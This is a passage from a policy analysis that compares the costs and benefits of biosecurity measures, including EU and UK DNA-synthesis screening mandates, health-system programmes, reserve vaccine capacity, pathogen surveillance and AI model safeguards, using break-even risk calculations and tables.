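*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis in which every £1 spent on mandatory screening of DNA orders brings £3.50 in security benefits. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published the analysis in December 2025, and the government invited the centre to present it to officials, according to *Genetics* (2026), a parliamentary answer from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology.

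RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) adapts the same model, so the two results are not independent. It estimates that an EU-wide mandate would cost an average of €660 million a year over ten years and prevent €4.1 billion in harm, or about €6 for every €1. (The summary gives the average net benefit as €4.6 billion a year, but in the detailed results that is the figure for 2036, and the average is €3.5 billion.)

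A rule that covered only EU-funded research would return about €7 per euro, slightly more than the mandate, but would stop only 6% of attacks, compared with 35% under the mandate. Choosing the mandate over the narrower rule adds about €3.2 billion in benefits for €520 million in costs, so on these figures the mandate is the better choice despite its lower return per euro.

The estimated benefits depend mostly on the assumed annual chance of a catastrophe. RAND Europe takes the survey's 1.5% as the annual chance, with current AI, of an event about as harmful as COVID-19. But the survey question was about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and COVID-19 killed about 21 million, according to the estimate Glennerster and colleagues use. RAND Europe's model uses a 1% chance in 2027 and raises it as the market for synthetic DNA grows.

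RAND Europe calculates that the mandate would not break even if the annual chance of a COVID-sized event were below 0.06%. If the average epidemic in the survey's category kills 2.5 million people, about an eighth as many as a COVID-sized event, and harm is proportional to deaths, the break-even risk rises to about 0.5%. The survey's estimate of 1.5% is still above that level, but its baseline of 0.3% is not. If every epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the break-even risk would be about 13%.

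This correction is harsh in one respect, because RAND Europe counts only harm to the EU, where about one in 18 of the world's people live. Preventing an epidemic would also benefit everyone else, so a mandate that looks marginal for Europeans could be an excellent investment for the world.

Hovde and colleagues report that about 80% of synthetic DNA orders are already screened, and that US researchers with federal funding must buy from companies that screen. Screening the last fifth of orders may still reduce risk more than screening the first four-fifths, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check. RAND Europe accounts for this by modelling attackers who split their orders, import DNA or look for suppliers that break the rules. Even with a screening mandate, 65% of attacks succeed in its model, mostly because the attackers order from abroad. Accidents in laboratories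 with permission to handle dangerous pathogens make up roughly a quarter of the modelled risk, and screening doesn't prevent them.

The largest cost is lost research, at an average of €310 million a year. RAND Europe expects the mandate to reduce DNA orders in the EU by 0.6%, at a loss of about €1,000 per order. The mandate would fail if more than 11% of research stopped or moved abroad. That seems unlikely, since synthetic DNA usually accounts for less than 1% of research budgets. However, RAND Europe doesn't fully count long-term effects on innovation, some of which can't be observed, such as the loss of a vaccine that a discouraged researcher would have developed.

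Each of these break-even points changes one assumption and holds the others fixed. If the estimates of risk and harm per event were both five times too high, the mandate would cost more than its benefits are worth, although it would still be worthwhile if only one of them were.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for model safeguards. Their benefit is the reduction in risk beyond what AI companies' existing protections achieve, and their drawbacks include the time biologists lose when a model refuses a legitimate question.

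### Extinction and future generations

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie price a programme to bring every country's health systems up to minimum international standards. Extending a World Bank estimate, they put the cost at $250 billion over a century. The cost of saving one year of life is then

*C*/(*N* × *L* × *R*),

where *C* is the programme's cost, *N* is the expected number of events in the century, *L* is the years of life lost in each, and *R* is the share of the harm that the programme prevents. They assume that it prevents 20% of the harm from ordinary attacks. For extinction they assume only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everyone would probably design a disease to overcome medical defences.

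| Risk | Cost per year of life, no discounting | With a 5% annual discount |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly attacks that kill 1–10 people | $25–250 million | not given |
| One attack a century that kills 10,000–100,000 | $250,000–2.5 million | not given |
| Extinction, 2008 poll | $0.13–5 | $1,300–52,000 |
| Extinction, laboratory research | $31–1,600 | $330,000–16 million |
| Extinction, terrorism and war | $18–50 | $190,000–500,000 |

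The undiscounted figures for extinction are low because they count everyone who would never be born. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for the next 1.6 million years, or about 10¹⁶ years of life. If each year of life is worth $100,000, a common limit for health spending in rich countries, the programme is worth its cost even if the chance of extinction is 1 in 40 million per century, which is far below every estimate in the published range.

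Millett and Snyder-Beattie defend counting these lives by pointing out that most detailed philosophical work gives future people equal weight. But if the programme looks worthwhile on any estimate, the calculation is little help in deciding how much to spend. The result also depends on the 1% reduction, which is a guess. If better clinics would do nothing against a disease designed to kill everyone, the programme would prevent no extinctions, however many future lives were at stake.

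Discounting future benefits makes the probability matter again. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that the programme is then worthwhile if the annual risk of extinction is above 0.0001, or 1% a century. This seems to be a mistake, because in their own results at a 5% discount rate, the programme costs $100,000 per year of life saved when the risk is about 0.03% a century. The 1% estimate from the 2022 tournament's biorisk experts is well above this lower threshold, while the superforecasters' 0.01% is below it. People who ignore distant generations therefore still have to decide which group to believe.

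### Measures that also work against natural pandemics

That calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing natural pandemics. According to the World Bank, better health systems would prevent at least 20% of them. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that a natural pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 occurs about once every 105 years. If the programme prevented a fifth of those, it would save about 4 million lives per century. It would cost about $1,200 per year of life saved if each death prevented saved 50 years, or $6,000 if each saved 10. The programme is therefore a good investment even if nobody ever releases an engineered virus.

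Glennerster and colleagues estimate expected losses from natural pandemics at $712 billion a year. They propose spending $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterward on enough manufacturing capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months. They calculate a net benefit of $735 billion, compared with more than $200 billion if governments wait until the next pandemic to invest. Investing early therefore adds over $500 billion.

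At a 4% discount rate, the programme costs the equivalent of $7.4 billion a year, so it pays for itself if it avoids about 1% of the expected losses. Halving the frequency of pandemics reduces those losses to $356 billion a year, and removing the cap on how deadly a pandemic can be raises them to $1.5 trillion. The case for the programme holds under either change. Adding the 12,000 AI-related deaths that Righetti estimates would raise the losses by only a few per cent, so a government can approve vaccine capacity without first settling how much AI adds to the risk.

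Companies are unlikely to build this capacity on their own. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while the capacity to make one course a year, if available early, was worth about $5,800 to society. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Che and colleagues) likewise finds that manufacturers often have too little incentive to expand or work quickly.

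Early detection has a similar advantage. The UK government is testing metagenomic surveillance, which looks for genetic material from any pathogen in wastewater and clinical samples. If a worldwide network cost $1 billion a year, then at $1.3 million per death averted, it would need to reduce deaths from COVID-sized natural pandemics by only about 0.4%. If human-caused epidemics were the only concern, with a 0.3% chance of one each year and 2.5 million deaths in each, it would need to reduce deaths by 10%.

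General spending on health security is the natural comparison. UKHSA estimates that its own work returns £7.20 for every £1 spent, with a range of £5 to £21. This is an average over existing work, and additional spending may return less, but the average is higher than either estimate for screening.

An engineered virus might evade vaccines that work against natural diseases. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore favour broad defences, such as vaccine templates that scientists can adapt quickly and tests that can detect an unknown pathogen.

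### Acting on the mean or the median

The benefit of prevention is proportional to the probability of a catastrophe, which is an argument for using the mean of experts' estimates rather than the median. The choice can determine whether a policy appears to be worth its cost. The EU mandate would break even at a risk of about 0.5%, which is above the experts' median baseline of 0.3% in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey. But the mean would exceed 0.5% if the most worried quarter of the experts averaged more than 2%.

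One person who answers 50% can raise the mean enough to justify almost any budget. A policymaker can avoid this problem by deciding how much to trust the worried forecasters. Suppose the true risk is either 0.05% or, as the worried forecasters believe, 5%. The mandate then breaks even if the higher figure has about a 9% chance of being right. Someone who gives the worried forecasters a one-in-five chance of being right should support the mandate, even though they think those forecasters are probably wrong.

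Righetti's $100 billion estimate also comes from medians. The averages implied by his ranges differ by roughly 50,000 deaths a year, worth about $450 billion at the value he uses for a life or $65 billion at the global value.

### Which measures stay worthwhile

The table compares five measures at three levels of human-caused risk. The estimates assume 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and $1.3 million per death, except the one for the EU mandate, which uses RAND Europe's values and counts only harm to the EU. The $1 billion costs are illustrative.

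| Measure | No human-caused risk | 0.3% a year | 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better health systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reserve vaccine capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early detection, $1 billion a year | If it cuts all pandemic deaths by 0.4% | If it cuts them by 0.4% | If it cuts them by 0.3% |
| EU screening mandate | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Model safeguards, $1 billion a year | No | If they remove a tenth of the risk | If they remove a fiftieth of the risk |

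AI safeguards can remove a tenth of the risk only if AI causes at least a tenth of it, so their value depends more than that of any other measure on the disputed evidence about uplift.

The benefits of different measures also overlap, so governments can't add them up. In the survey's scenario, if screening and safeguards each independently stopped the same share of AI's added risk, the first one adopted would cut the annual risk by about 0.64 percentage points and the second by about 0.21. On the table's assumptions, the first is worth about $21 billion a year and the second about $7 billion. A government that already requires screening should use the smaller figure when deciding how much to spend on safeguards.
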